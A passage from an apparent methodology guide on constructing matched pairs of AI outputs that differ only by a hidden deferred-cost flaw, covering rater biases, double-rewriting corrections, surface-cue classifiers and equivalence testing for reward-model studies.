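Specific warnings can greatly reduce how often people accept an AI's errors. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers put hedges on every turn where the AI was wrong and no others, acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 29 fell on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones, and none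 of the changes in acceptance were statistically significant.

A warning also reduces the cost of the flaw. In the clinic example, a warning that led four out of five managers to change the date would cut the expected cost from $11,160 to $2,232. The rater would then judge a much smaller flaw than the one in the builder's record.

The builder has three main choices:

| Choice | Example | What a preference for the clean plan measures |
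|---|---|---|
| Silence in both plans | No comment on the deletion dates | Whether raters find the flaw unaided and give it weight |
| Warning in the flawed plan only | "The auditors will need this log in November." | The weight of a known and partly avoidable flaw, mixed with raters' opinion of the warning |
| Same general caveat in both plans | "Check this plan against your legal duties before you start." | Whether raters find the flaw and give it weight after a reminder to check |

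Saying nothing about the risk is the best default for finding out what raters reward in ordinary comparisons, because an AI system that had overlooked the risk would also say nothing. The drawback is that a rater who spots the flaw may object to the missing warning as well as to the early deletion, and may draw conclusions about the author.

The shared caveat keeps the wording and the expressed confidence equal, but it may prompt raters to look for problems they would otherwise have missed. It may also make them more lenient, because the plan did tell the manager to check. A more specific caveat, such as "check the deletion dates", would point raters to the flaw. The builder can estimate the effect of the shared caveat by showing the pair without the caveat to one group of raters and the pair with it to another. If the second group chooses the clean plan much more often, many raters in the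 first group probably missed the flaw.

If only one plan includes a warning, the ratings are hard to interpret, since some raters will reward the warning's honesty and others will dislike the doubt. To measure how much weight raters give to a flaw they know about, researchers should describe the flaw in the rating instructions and leave both plans unchanged.

### Effort as a sign of quality

People often treat effort as evidence of quality, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Justin Kruger and three colleagues tested it in three experiments in 2004. In the first, people rated a poem more highly when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4. In the second, people compared two paintings. Half of them heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. Each group tended to prefer the painting that had supposedly taken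 longer, and self-described art experts relied on effort as much as the others did.

The third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. Raters thought more highly of a piece if they believed the smith had spent 110 hours on it rather than 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred. This suggests that perceived effort affects ratings most when quality is hard to see, as it is with a deferred-cost flaw.

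The evidence for the heuristic is uneven. FORRT's replication record, *The effort heuristic*, lists a 2023 study by Ziano and colleagues that reproduced the painting result but not the poem result. A revised poem experiment gave mixed results. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) found that the inference depends on what people believe about art. They prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent, and this changed whether participants took effort as a sign of quality.

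The effort a machine displays can affect how people judge its work more than the effort it actually makes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments by Buell and Norton in which people used simulated travel and dating websites. People valued the service more when the site displayed its search while they waited, but the number of sites it actually searched made no difference. However, the review also cites a finding that people trusted slow algorithmic predictions less, because they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm.

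Perceived effort also correlates with rated quality for AI text. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants thought AI responses had taken more effort than human ones. The more effort they attributed to one source relative to the other, the higher they rated its responses. The same participants gave both ratings, so a good response may have made them assume more effort.

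### Visible reasoning

Many AI systems show a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that the model produces before its answer, or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such text affects people who can't check the answer. High-school graduates judged AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. There were five conditions with 25 people in each:

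| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The last column follows from the study's accuracy figures. These only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2. People who saw only the answer also had the highest rate of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, at 47.3 percent. With 25 people per condition, all these differences are uncertain. Since a trace or an explanation can make people more likely to accept an answer, either both versions in a matched pair must have one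 or neither must.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a larger experiment that supports this. In it, 752 people made hiring decisions with advice from an AI model. In the second half, participants knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and knew that the AI lacked this information. They agreed with its advice in 77.3 percent of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent when they saw a brief version and 81.7 percent when they saw an extensive one. Seeing any reasoning mattered more than its length, so shortening the trace in one version would probably not remove its influence.

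The simplest solution is to show no reasoning trace with either version. A trace can give away the flaw, for example if the model writes that it will copy the tax formula to save time. Generating a new trace for each version would also introduce differences unrelated to the flaw, as with any two independent samples. If the study has to include reasoning, the builder should edit a single trace to use with both versions and check that it fits each.

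### Waiting and streaming

The way a text appears on screen can change raters' choices even when every word is the same. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote on the answers. From March 2026 the site sometimes reused a stored answer when somebody repeated a question, and a random draw helped decide when. A new answer streamed onto the screen as the model wrote it and typically took 4.3 seconds to finish. A stored answer usually filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds.

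Across 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57 percent of its votes, excluding ties, when it streamed and 29 percent when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant copy superficial or incorrect. A 27-point difference could easily hide the effect of a deferred-cost flaw or create a false one. When both answers were stored copies, the left one won 49 percent of the time, so neither side had an advantage.

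Once an answer was streaming, extra waiting had no detectable benefit. The researchers estimated the effect of delay in about 80,000 votes by using days when a model's provider was busy. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, a range that includes zero.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) found a small benefit from a longer delay before the first word. In the study, 240 people used GPT-4o for writing or advice, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds and the same streaming speed afterwards. Average ratings for thoughtfulness were 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. People also found the responses more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The delay had no significant effect on trust, clarity or the number of requests people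 made. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

These results are compatible because Tan and colleagues delayed the start of the answer, while the votes on compar:IA reflect the total time it took. In a comparison of finished texts, the builder can avoid both effects by showing the two versions in full at the same time. Delivery speed can't affect a reward model that receives only text, but explanations and test reports still can.

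### Signs of effort to equalise

| Sign of effort | What to do |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Use the same text, with only statements that are true of both versions |
| Reasoning trace | Leave it out of both, or edit one trace for both |
| Reported tests | Run the same tests on both versions and report them in the same words |
| Files touched | Change the same number of files |
| Delivery speed | Show both complete texts at once, or stream both at the same speed |

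A version with one shared tax rule may need only one test, while a version with three copies of the rule needs a test for each. The builder should still run all three tests on both versions, because a longer list of passed tests would make the flawed version look more thorough.

The clean version can also touch more files than the flawed one. Suppose the request is to add a discount to three existing modules, each in its own file. A clean version that puts the rule in a new file touches four files, while a flawed version that copies the rule into each module touches three. If the rule belongs in one of the existing modules, the builder can put it there and have the other two call it, so both versions touch three files.

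## Correcting for accidental changes made by rewriting

A human editor can swap two file names in a clinic's plan in a minute and easily confirm that nothing else has changed. But a study that needs thousands of pairs usually has to use an AI model for the editing, and models rarely change only what they are told to. They also fix typos, smooth the grammar or shift the tone. A rater who compares an original with its rewrite responds to these accidental, or off-target, changes as well as to the flaw.

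*VoirDire* (2026) divides the difference between a text and its rewrite into four parts. For a matched pair, these are the flaw itself, accidental changes to immediate quality, other accidental changes such as a new tone, and noise in the judge's scores. Averaging over many pairs removes the noise, but it can't remove accidental changes that nearly always go in the same direction, such as better grammar in every rewrite.

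Researchers often compare originals with rewrites anyway. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on answers paired with improved or worsened rewrites of themselves. They acknowledge that rewriting may change other features too. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer. To correct for this, they show the model the same two answers with an unrelated question and train it to treat them as tied. This can teach a reward model to ignore accidental differences, but it doesn't measure how large they were.

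### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a correction that doesn't require a list of the off-target changes. It starts from the average treatment effect (ATE), the general name for the effect that a matched pair measures:

ATE = average of [R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here R is the score, x is the request, and y(1) and y(0) are the same response with and without an attribute. In a matched pair, y(1) is the clean version and y(0) is the flawed one.

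Usually only one of the two responses exists, and a model has to write the other. Let Re(y, w) be the model's rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. The rewrite error is the score of this rewrite minus the score of a perfect one:

error = R(x, Re(y, w)) − R(x, y(w))

Nobody can measure this error directly, because anyone who had the perfect version wouldn't need the rewrite. RATE avoids the problem by leaving the original out of the comparison. The model rewrites the text, then rewrites the result back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites:

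| The original was | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Clean | R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) |
| Flawed | R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Each row subtracts the flawed rewrite's score from the clean rewrite's score. If the model fixes typos in every rewrite, neither text has any, so typos can't affect the difference.

The average of the first row over all the clean originals estimates the effect of the flaw in texts that began clean. The average of the second row over the flawed originals estimates the effect in texts that began flawed. The ATE estimate is the mean of the two averages, weighted by the number of originals of each kind. The two averages can differ for good reasons. For example, a repeated tax formula may bother raters more in a tidy program than in a messy one.

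The method also works when raters choose between two texts instead of scoring each one. The two rewrites form the matched pair, and raters never see the original. This requires only one more rewrite per text. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### A worked example

Suppose that a clean plan scores 2.0, that the flaw removes 0.3 points, and that rewriting adds 0.4 points by polishing the prose.

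| Text | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean original | | 2.0 |
| Rewrite with the flaw | 2.0 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Rewrite of that rewrite, without the flaw | 2.0 + 0.4 | 2.4 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1, so the flaw seems to improve the plan. Comparing the two rewrites gives 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, the correct difference. By the reward-model formula, a rater would pick the clean version 48 percent of the time in the first comparison and 57 percent in the second.

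If the original is flawed, comparing it with a single rewrite errs in the other direction and overstates the flaw's effect. The original scores 1.7 and its clean rewrite scores 2.4, so the flaw seems to lower the score by 0.7 points. Rewriting the clean plan to put the flaw back gives 2.1, and the two rewrites again differ by 0.3.

A builder who starts half the pairs from clean plans and half from flawed ones could also get 0.3 by averaging −0.1 and 0.7, without rewriting anything twice. But this works only if rewriting improves both kinds of original equally. If the flawed plans came from a hastier author, they would have more typos to fix, and the average would be wrong. Rewriting twice doesn't depend on how rough the originals were.

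### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions, and that its typical error halves when the number of texts quadruples.

1. **Off-target changes don't depend on the direction of rewriting.** The model need not make the same accidental changes every time, but it must be equally likely to make them when it adds the attribute and when it removes it.
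2. **Their effect on the score is additive.** The score is the sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on everything that rewriting leaves alone, and the other depends on the features that rewriting may disturb.

Under these assumptions, the disturbed features contribute the same amount on average to both rewrites, so subtracting one score from the other cancels them.

The formal version of the first assumption also requires that changes do not build up over successive rewrites. In the worked example, the second rewrite kept the 0.4 points gained from the first and added nothing more. If every rewrite added another 0.4 points, the second would score 2.8 and the flaw would seem to lower the score by 0.7. A third rewrite that puts the flaw back can reveal this build-up. It should score 2.1, the same as the first, but with build-up it would score 2.9.

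The second assumption fails if off-target changes make the flaw easier or harder to notice. For example, raters might skim a plan full of typos but read a polished one closely, so the flaw lowers the rating by 0.3 points in the rough plan and 0.5 in the polished one. RATE would then estimate a 0.5-point drop, which is correct for polished plans but too large for the originals. This matters less if the originals come from a current AI model, because its writing needs little polishing.

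### What the tests of RATE found

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute whose true effect they knew. They measured whether starting with a vowel changes the score a reward model gives a film review, which it should not. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel.

One such review, with typos in 30 percent of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to start with a consonant and also fixed all the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When the model restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) therefore makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, but the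 double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, a model that only labels text as positive or negative. As the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted. On real reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than plain comparisons did.

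These tests are good evidence that rewriting twice removes differences between the originals. But they are a much easier test of the first assumption, because replacing an opening vowel is practically the same edit as replacing an opening consonant.

Rewriting can also fail because the attribute doesn't fit the text. Reber and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". A model may produce something equally odd when it has to add a latent risk to a plan with no natural place for one, so a builder should drop such plans before rewriting.

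### When adding and removing a flaw leave different changes

Removing technical debt can give a model more chances to change something else than adding it does. For example, a model can duplicate a tax rule by copying a formula into a few functions. To undo the duplication, it has to find every copy, create a shared function, name it and decide where to put it.

Trivedi and Schmitt describe their cleaning agent's edits as "of a different shape" from their degrading agent's. Their comment check supports this. The two versions of the one cleaned repository it covered differed by only 54 comment lines, compared with thousands for the worst degraded repository. But these were different repositories, and another degraded pair differed by only 258 comment lines, so the direction of editing may not be the whole explanation.

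*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions with the same model. GPT-5-mini had to add a behaviour to one answer and remove it from another while changing as little else as possible. AI judges rated the edits from 1 to 10 on 50 pairs of answers. One judge gave an average of 9.38 for adding and 7.97 for removing, and another gave 9.44 and 8.43. In one example, the behaviour was to answer a question directly before giving background. Adding it took one short sentence in front of an unchanged paragraph, but removing it meant rewriting two sentences. The results show that a builder can't assume the two directions cause equal off-target changes. They don't show which direction is harder for a deferred-cost flaw, because the behaviours tested were features of style and content that a reward model scored highly.

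Unequal changes bias the double-rewrite estimate:

estimate = true effect + (gain when removing the flaw − gain when adding it)

The two gains are the average effects of off-target changes on the score. Suppose planting the flaw in the example plan now adds only 0.1 points by accident, while removing it still adds 0.4. The flawed rewrite scores 2.0 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.8 and the clean one scores 2.4, so the estimate is 0.6, twice the true effect. If the gains were swapped, the estimate would be zero.

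Using more texts doesn't reduce the bias, and neither does starting from both clean and flawed originals, because every double-rewrite pair has the same imbalance. Single rewrites, averaged over both starting points, have half the bias here, provided that the originals were equally rough. Starting from the clean plan gives 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, starting from the flawed one gives 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7, and the average is 0.45.

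### Detecting and preventing the imbalance

The simplest check uses a small set of handmade pairs whose versions differ only in the flaw, such as the two billing programs. The model adds the flaw to each clean version and then removes it, and removes the flaw from each flawed version and then adds it back. Each text ends with the flaw only if it started with it, so any difference between its original and final scores comes from off-target changes. In the example, the clean plan would rise from 2.0 to 2.4 and the flawed one from 1.7 to 1.8. The bias is the difference between these gains, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The builder can subtract this bias from estimates for similar texts, and can look for its cause by comparing word counts, comments and names before and after rewriting.

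As with the clinic's plans, the builder can also turn the two rewrites into a null pair by changing the request so that the flaw does no harm. If a preference remains, it probably comes from off-target changes, though the reward model may also score duplicated code lower regardless of the request.

It also helps to know how much raters react to rewriting in general. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls every such edit a "compound treatment" because it combines the intended change with incidental changes in wording. It recommends comparing the edit's effect with that of paraphrases that change a similar number of tokens. If paraphrases move the scores just as much, there is no good evidence that raters are responding to the flaw. But a paraphrase neither adds nor removes the flaw, so this comparison can't reveal an imbalance between edits that add it and edits that remove it.

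Unequal results from clean and flawed originals don't prove an imbalance either. He and colleagues give an example in which someone asks how many legs a MacBook has, and the worse answer claims it has four. Adding a description of the computer's physical structure to that answer raised its score by 5.7 points, possibly because the description corrected the mistake. Removing the description from the better answer, which was still right without it, lowered its score by only 0.7.

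Preventing off-target changes is better than correcting for them. He et al. had a model first quote the passages that showed the behaviour and then edit around those quotations. The averages rose to 9.60 for adding the behaviour and 9.32 for removing it, which closed most of the gap. Some of the gain may come from a filter that discarded unclear cases. For code, a short script can often replace a function call with its formula and later restore the call, with no off-target changes in either direction.

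### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Some collections of outputs can't be turned into pairs by editing, for example because people have already rated them. Researchers can then use statistical methods to compare texts with and without the flaw, adjusting for other differences that affect the ratings.

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, do this with the internal representation of a language model, the list of numbers that the model computes as it writes a text. A language model either writes the texts or repeats existing ones word for word, and the researcher saves the representation. A neural network then reduces it to a shorter summary, the deconfounder, which keeps the features other than the flaw that help to predict ratings. The estimate is

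effect = average of [μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π)]

For each text, T is 1 if it has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is its rating. For texts with the same summary, μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted ratings with and without the flaw, and π is the probability that a text has the flaw. The last two terms correct for errors in the predictions.

The summary is necessary because the full representation reveals whether the text has the flaw. If π were always 0 or 1, no flawed text would have a comparable clean one, and the formula would divide by zero. Imai and Nakamura therefore assume separability, which means that the flaw and the other features that affect ratings must not be functions of each other.

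The method needs an open model whose internal numbers are accessible, settings that make its output repeatable, and a label and a rating for each text. In simulations with politicians' biographies, it worked well with as few as 1,000 texts when separability held. When the treatment and the other feature were overlapping topics, every method tested did badly.

They also applied it to 5,291 ratings of real candidates' biographies on a 0 to 100 scale. A military background raised ratings by an estimated 4.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points. Nobody knows the true effect, but 45.7 points is hard to believe.

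A builder can check separability by looking for values of π close to 0 or 1. Imai and Nakamura also suggest having a person or a model change only the feature of interest, then collecting new ratings to see whether the estimate stays the same. A builder can therefore use a few good matched pairs to test a statistical estimate made from a much larger set of ordinary outputs.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) create the variation themselves by strengthening one feature, the treatment, while a model writes. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into many parts. They call the results "quasi-counterfactual" because strengthening one feature usually disturbs related ones. To adjust for this, they represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its content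 and style. Because the embedding almost perfectly predicts the treatment, they subtract the part of each number that the treatment predicts and use the remainder as a control.

They prove that the error is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much other features still differ between the two groups after the adjustment, and L measures how strongly ratings respond to those features. If L were 1 and δ were 0.2, the error could reach 0.4 points, more than the effect of the flaw in the worked example. A builder can't calculate this limit in practice, because nobody measures the other features separately.

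The subtraction can also remove too much. If strengthening the feature makes texts 20 words longer on average, the treatment predicts part of each text's length. The subtraction then removes the 20-word gap from the controls, so the estimate still includes the effect of the extra words. In simulations with a true effect of 5, the adjusted controls gave much smaller errors than the full embeddings. But Feldman and colleagues generated the simulated ratings from the adjusted controls, so this problem could hardly have shown up.

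The method also needs a lot of text. The researchers took 300 texts from each of three collections and wrote 25 versions of each for every feature, for a total of 607,500 texts. The method suits broad qualities such as civility better than most deferred-cost flaws, because a model is unlikely to have a single internal feature for something as specific as deleting a clinic's archive before an audit.

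### Flaws that always bring something else with them

*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) points out that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning. Better editing sometimes solves this, but not when the flaw itself causes the other change. For example, the copied discount rule adds lines to the program however carefully the model rewrites it.

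RATE can't remove this difference because the extra lines appear whenever the model adds the flaw and disappear whenever the model removes it. The subtraction therefore doesn't cancel them, and the estimate measures the duplication and the length together. Imai and Nakamura's method fails because length is a function of the flaw, which violates separability. Wibisono and Wang cite Tierney and colleagues' argument that adjusting for a text's representation can itself cause bias when the representation encodes the treatment.

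No estimator can recover a comparison that the texts don't contain, so the builder needs some flawed programs that are no longer than their clean versions to separate the effect of duplication from the effect of length.

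## Testing whether the two versions look equally good today

Two versions can match in length, tone and wording while one is still more useful or more attractive today. Finished pairs should therefore pass four tests before the main study, with the cheapest first so that experts see only pairs that have passed the others.

| Test | What it judges | What leads to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Each pair | A failed test, an unplanned difference in facts, or a measurement outside the limits |
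| Surface-only classifier | The whole set | The classifier picks out the clean versions clearly more often than chance |
| Human ratings | The whole set | Raters may prefer one version for present use by more than a set margin |
| Expert review | Each pair | An expert finds a present-day difference or a second flaw, or can defend the planted one |

The two middle tests apply to the whole set because one pair is too little data to train a classifier, and few builders can collect hundreds of ratings for each pair. The automatic checks are the ones from the earlier steps, such as running the same tests on both programs, comparing fact lists, and counting words, comments and headings.

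### A classifier that sees only the surface

A surface-only classifier tries to tell the clean version from the flawed one without access to the content. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses a logistic regression that combines 27 features, including word and sentence lengths and the rates of punctuation, digits and line breaks. When this method is applied to the matched pairs, the overall score shows whether surface features distinguish the two versions, and the scores for single features show which ones do.

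For matched pairs, the builder can measure both versions, subtract one set of measurements from the other, and reverse the subtraction in a random half of the pairs. The classifier trains on four fifths of the pairs and predicts which version is clean in the remaining fifth. This repeats until every pair has been tested, with all pairs from the same request kept in the same fifth. With 400 pairs, random guessing will rarely exceed 55 percent accuracy.

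The classifier's score measures how consistent a difference is, so the builder also has to check its size. The flawed billing program is three characters longer than the clean one. If every pair in a set had this difference, the classifier could be right every time, although no rater would notice it. If the flawed version is instead much longer in half the pairs and much shorter in the other half, the classifier may do no better than chance, but the limits for individual pairs catch this.

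Testing only a few features can miss an obvious difference. In two collections of abstracts in the detector study, formatting hardly separated human from machine text, but vocabulary separated them almost perfectly because of a gap in average word length. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface cues and applies it to RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. In one part, nine of the ten strongest cues to a rejected answer were features such as length and formatting. In another, none of 95 candidate features was significant, though that part may still have surface cues of a kind the search doesn't cover.

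*Style over Substance* (2026) illustrates how a set that fails this test can mislead. A reward model agreed with people's choices between descriptions of emotions 58.2 percent of the time, but only 50.6 percent of the time on the 310 pairs with matched lengths, which is no better than guessing. The drop could be due to chance because the matched sample is smaller, but much of the model's apparent skill may have been a response to length.

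### The artifact analysis in *Personalized RewardBench*

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller set of checks for *Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark of 2,830 answer pairs that tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy a list of the user's wishes and another to avoid them. Both answers were supposed to be good in general, so the researchers had much the same problem as someone planting a deferred-cost flaw.

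Ma and colleagues first used ROUGE-1 to measure the overlap in wording. The score reaches 1 when two texts use the same words equally often. The paired answers scored 0.39 to 0.41, depending on the subject area. Ma and colleagues consider this high, but it would be very low for a matched pair such as the two clinic plans, which score 1.

The researchers then trained two classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measurements, including length and punctuation. Both identified the preferred answers 61 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers conclude that style doesn't reliably reveal the preferred answer. That is true of any single answer, but several of the reward models they tested scored in the same range, so a model could get such a score from style alone, regardless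 of what the user wanted. The classifiers did have the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same collection.

The third check is better evidence that the reward models relied little on wording. Another model paraphrased every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. However, a paraphrase can leave differences in length or detail intact, so this check does not rule out reliance on those.

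A builder can paraphrase both plans in a sample of pairs in the same way and ask raters to compare them again. If the raters no longer prefer one version, they were probably reacting to the wording, unless the paraphrase also blurred the flaw. The paraphrases shouldn't replace the original pairs, because paraphrasing brings back the accidental differences that careful editing avoids.

Human annotators also rated every answer from 1 to 5:

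| Quality | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Meeting the user's wishes | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The ranges cover three subject areas. Ma and colleagues describe the general quality of both kinds of answer as similarly high. The gaps of 0.3 to 0.7 points are small compared with the gap in the last row, but a deferred-cost flaw may have a much smaller effect than ignoring everything the user wants. Gaps like these would be a reason to reject matched pairs if they reflected real differences in quality. But the same annotators had also judged whether each answer met the user's wishes, which may have influenced their quality ratings.

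### How a good pair can fail

Asking people to rate immediate quality is an unreliable way to check that it is equal, because raters who notice the flaw will mark the output down. Suppose 30 percent of raters spot the early deletion in the clinic's plan and choose the clean plan for that reason, while the others split evenly. The clean plan then gets 65 percent of the votes for "better quality", even though both plans serve the clinic equally well until the auditors arrive.

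If the builder keeps only pairs with equal ratings, the selection will favour flaws that raters don't notice or don't mind. The main study would then find that raters give deferred costs no weight, but only because the builder had removed the pairs in which raters did give them weight.

#### Rating separate features

One remedy is to replace the general question with narrower ones, such as whether the plan covers the request, how clear it is and whether its costs are within budget. These give raters less room to express concern about November.

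However, as with scores for confidence, raters' opinion of the whole plan can still affect each answer, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, lists it among the classic, well-documented effects in human essay rating and cites recent work that flags it in AI scoring too. A rater who has noticed the early deletion may call the whole plan less clear. The halo effect could also explain some of the gaps in *Personalized RewardBench*.

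A dislike of repeated formulas should affect results on tasks with a right answer much less than it affects a score for clarity. For example, the builder can ask programmers what `invoice_total` returns for a given list of prices, and compare their speed and accuracy on the two versions.

#### Hiding the flawed passage

The builder can also remove the passage that contains the flaw and have people rate the rest. The raters can't see the flaw, so any preference must come from something else. This works well when a model rewrote the whole text and may have polished one version more than the other.

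Hiding the sentence that differs doesn't work for the most carefully edited pairs. Without the last sentence of step 6, the two clinic plans are identical, so raters have nothing to compare. That sentence is also the one most likely to differ in clarity or tone. For these pairs, it is better to keep the sentence and remove the fact that makes it harmful from the request. Raters who don't see the lines about the auditors and the access log can still judge which plan is clearer, but they have no reason to expect trouble in November.

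#### Asking two questions

The third remedy lets raters notice the flaw and report it separately. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, the July 2026 study in which people ranked advice by immediate preference and by longer-term help, included a second experiment with 159 people. Each read four situations and ranked four replies to each, including one from a standard model and one from a model the researchers had retrained to vary its approach and improve its advice.

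The retrained model ranked above the standard one 49.5 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 45.8 to 53.3) when people judged what the advice seeker would most want now, and 56.3 percent of the time (52.4 to 60.1) when the same people judged what would help in the longer run. A single question about which reply was better would not have revealed this average difference of 6.8 points.

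The first answer was a guess about another person's wishes, and the second was only a prediction. The raters' forecasts were also not entirely favourable, because they thought the retrained model's advice was slightly more likely to do harm. The two questions don't always give different results. In the first experiment, models trained to imitate human advice ranked above the standard model in about a quarter of cases on both questions.

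That study defined immediate preference by comfort and emotional relief, which would make little sense for a billing program. A better question for a matched pair is about a use that ends before the flaw matters: "If you needed this program only for this month's invoices and would never change it, which version would you choose?" A rater who has seen the repeated formula can still honestly answer that the two are equal. The second question can then be which version would serve better over two years.

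This is the best of the three remedies for most pairs, because raters see the complete outputs and don't have to pretend they missed the flaw. The halo effect may still influence the first answer, so a few narrow tasks are a useful addition. The question about the future should come second, on a separate screen, because it prompts raters to look for later problems. For the same reason, nobody in this test should be a rater in the main study.

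### Showing that two versions are equal

Suppose 20 people answer the question about present use and 13 (65 percent) choose the clean version. Twenty coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 26 percent of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant. Reporting "no difference" would still be careless, because the result is also compatible with a strong preference for the clean version.

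Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of those articles based that conclusion on a non-significant result. A small or noisy study will often produce such a result even when the effect is real, so the fewer ratings a builder collects, the easier it would be to declare a pair matched.

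An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can show that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. With a margin of 5 points around 50 percent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Assume that the true share of choices for the clean version is 45 percent or less, and test whether the data contradict this.
2. Assume that it is 55 percent or more, and test that too.
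3. Accept the versions as equivalent only if the data contradict both assumptions at the 5 percent level.

This gives the same decision as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between 45 and 55 percent. The interval is 90 percent, rather than the usual 95, because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent risk of error.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) stresses the difference between equivalence and inconclusive data. If the interval runs from 48 to 58 percent, the builder has shown neither equivalence nor a difference and needs more ratings. If it runs from 56 to 62 percent, the set fails. A small difference can be statistically significant and still pass. If 52 percent of 5,000 independent choices go to the clean version, the difference is probably real, but the interval runs only from about 51 to 53 percent.

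#### How many judgments it takes

When the true share is 50 percent, the number of independent judgments required is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 0.25 / margin²

Here z₁ is 1.645, for a 5 percent significance level, and z₂ is 1.282, for an 80 percent chance of passing. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options. A margin of 0.05 gives 2.927² × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 860 judgments. This agrees with Lakens's table, which gives 1,713 people per group for comparing two groups at the same standardised margin, because testing one group against a fixed value needs half the per-group number.

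With about 860 judgments, the set passes only if the observed share is between 47.8 and 52.2 percent. With fewer than about 270, even an exact tie fails because the interval is wider than the margin allows.

The required number of judgments rises quickly if the true share is not exactly 50 percent or the margin is narrower. If the true share is 52 percent, which is well within the margin, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about 1,700 judgments. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises the requirement to about 3,400, even if the true share is 50 percent.

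A 5-point margin is sometimes too wide. If the flaw appears to move choices by 10 points in the main study, an undetected 5-point difference in immediate quality could account for half of that. Before seeing any ratings, the builder should decide what size of effect the main study needs to detect and choose a margin smaller than that.

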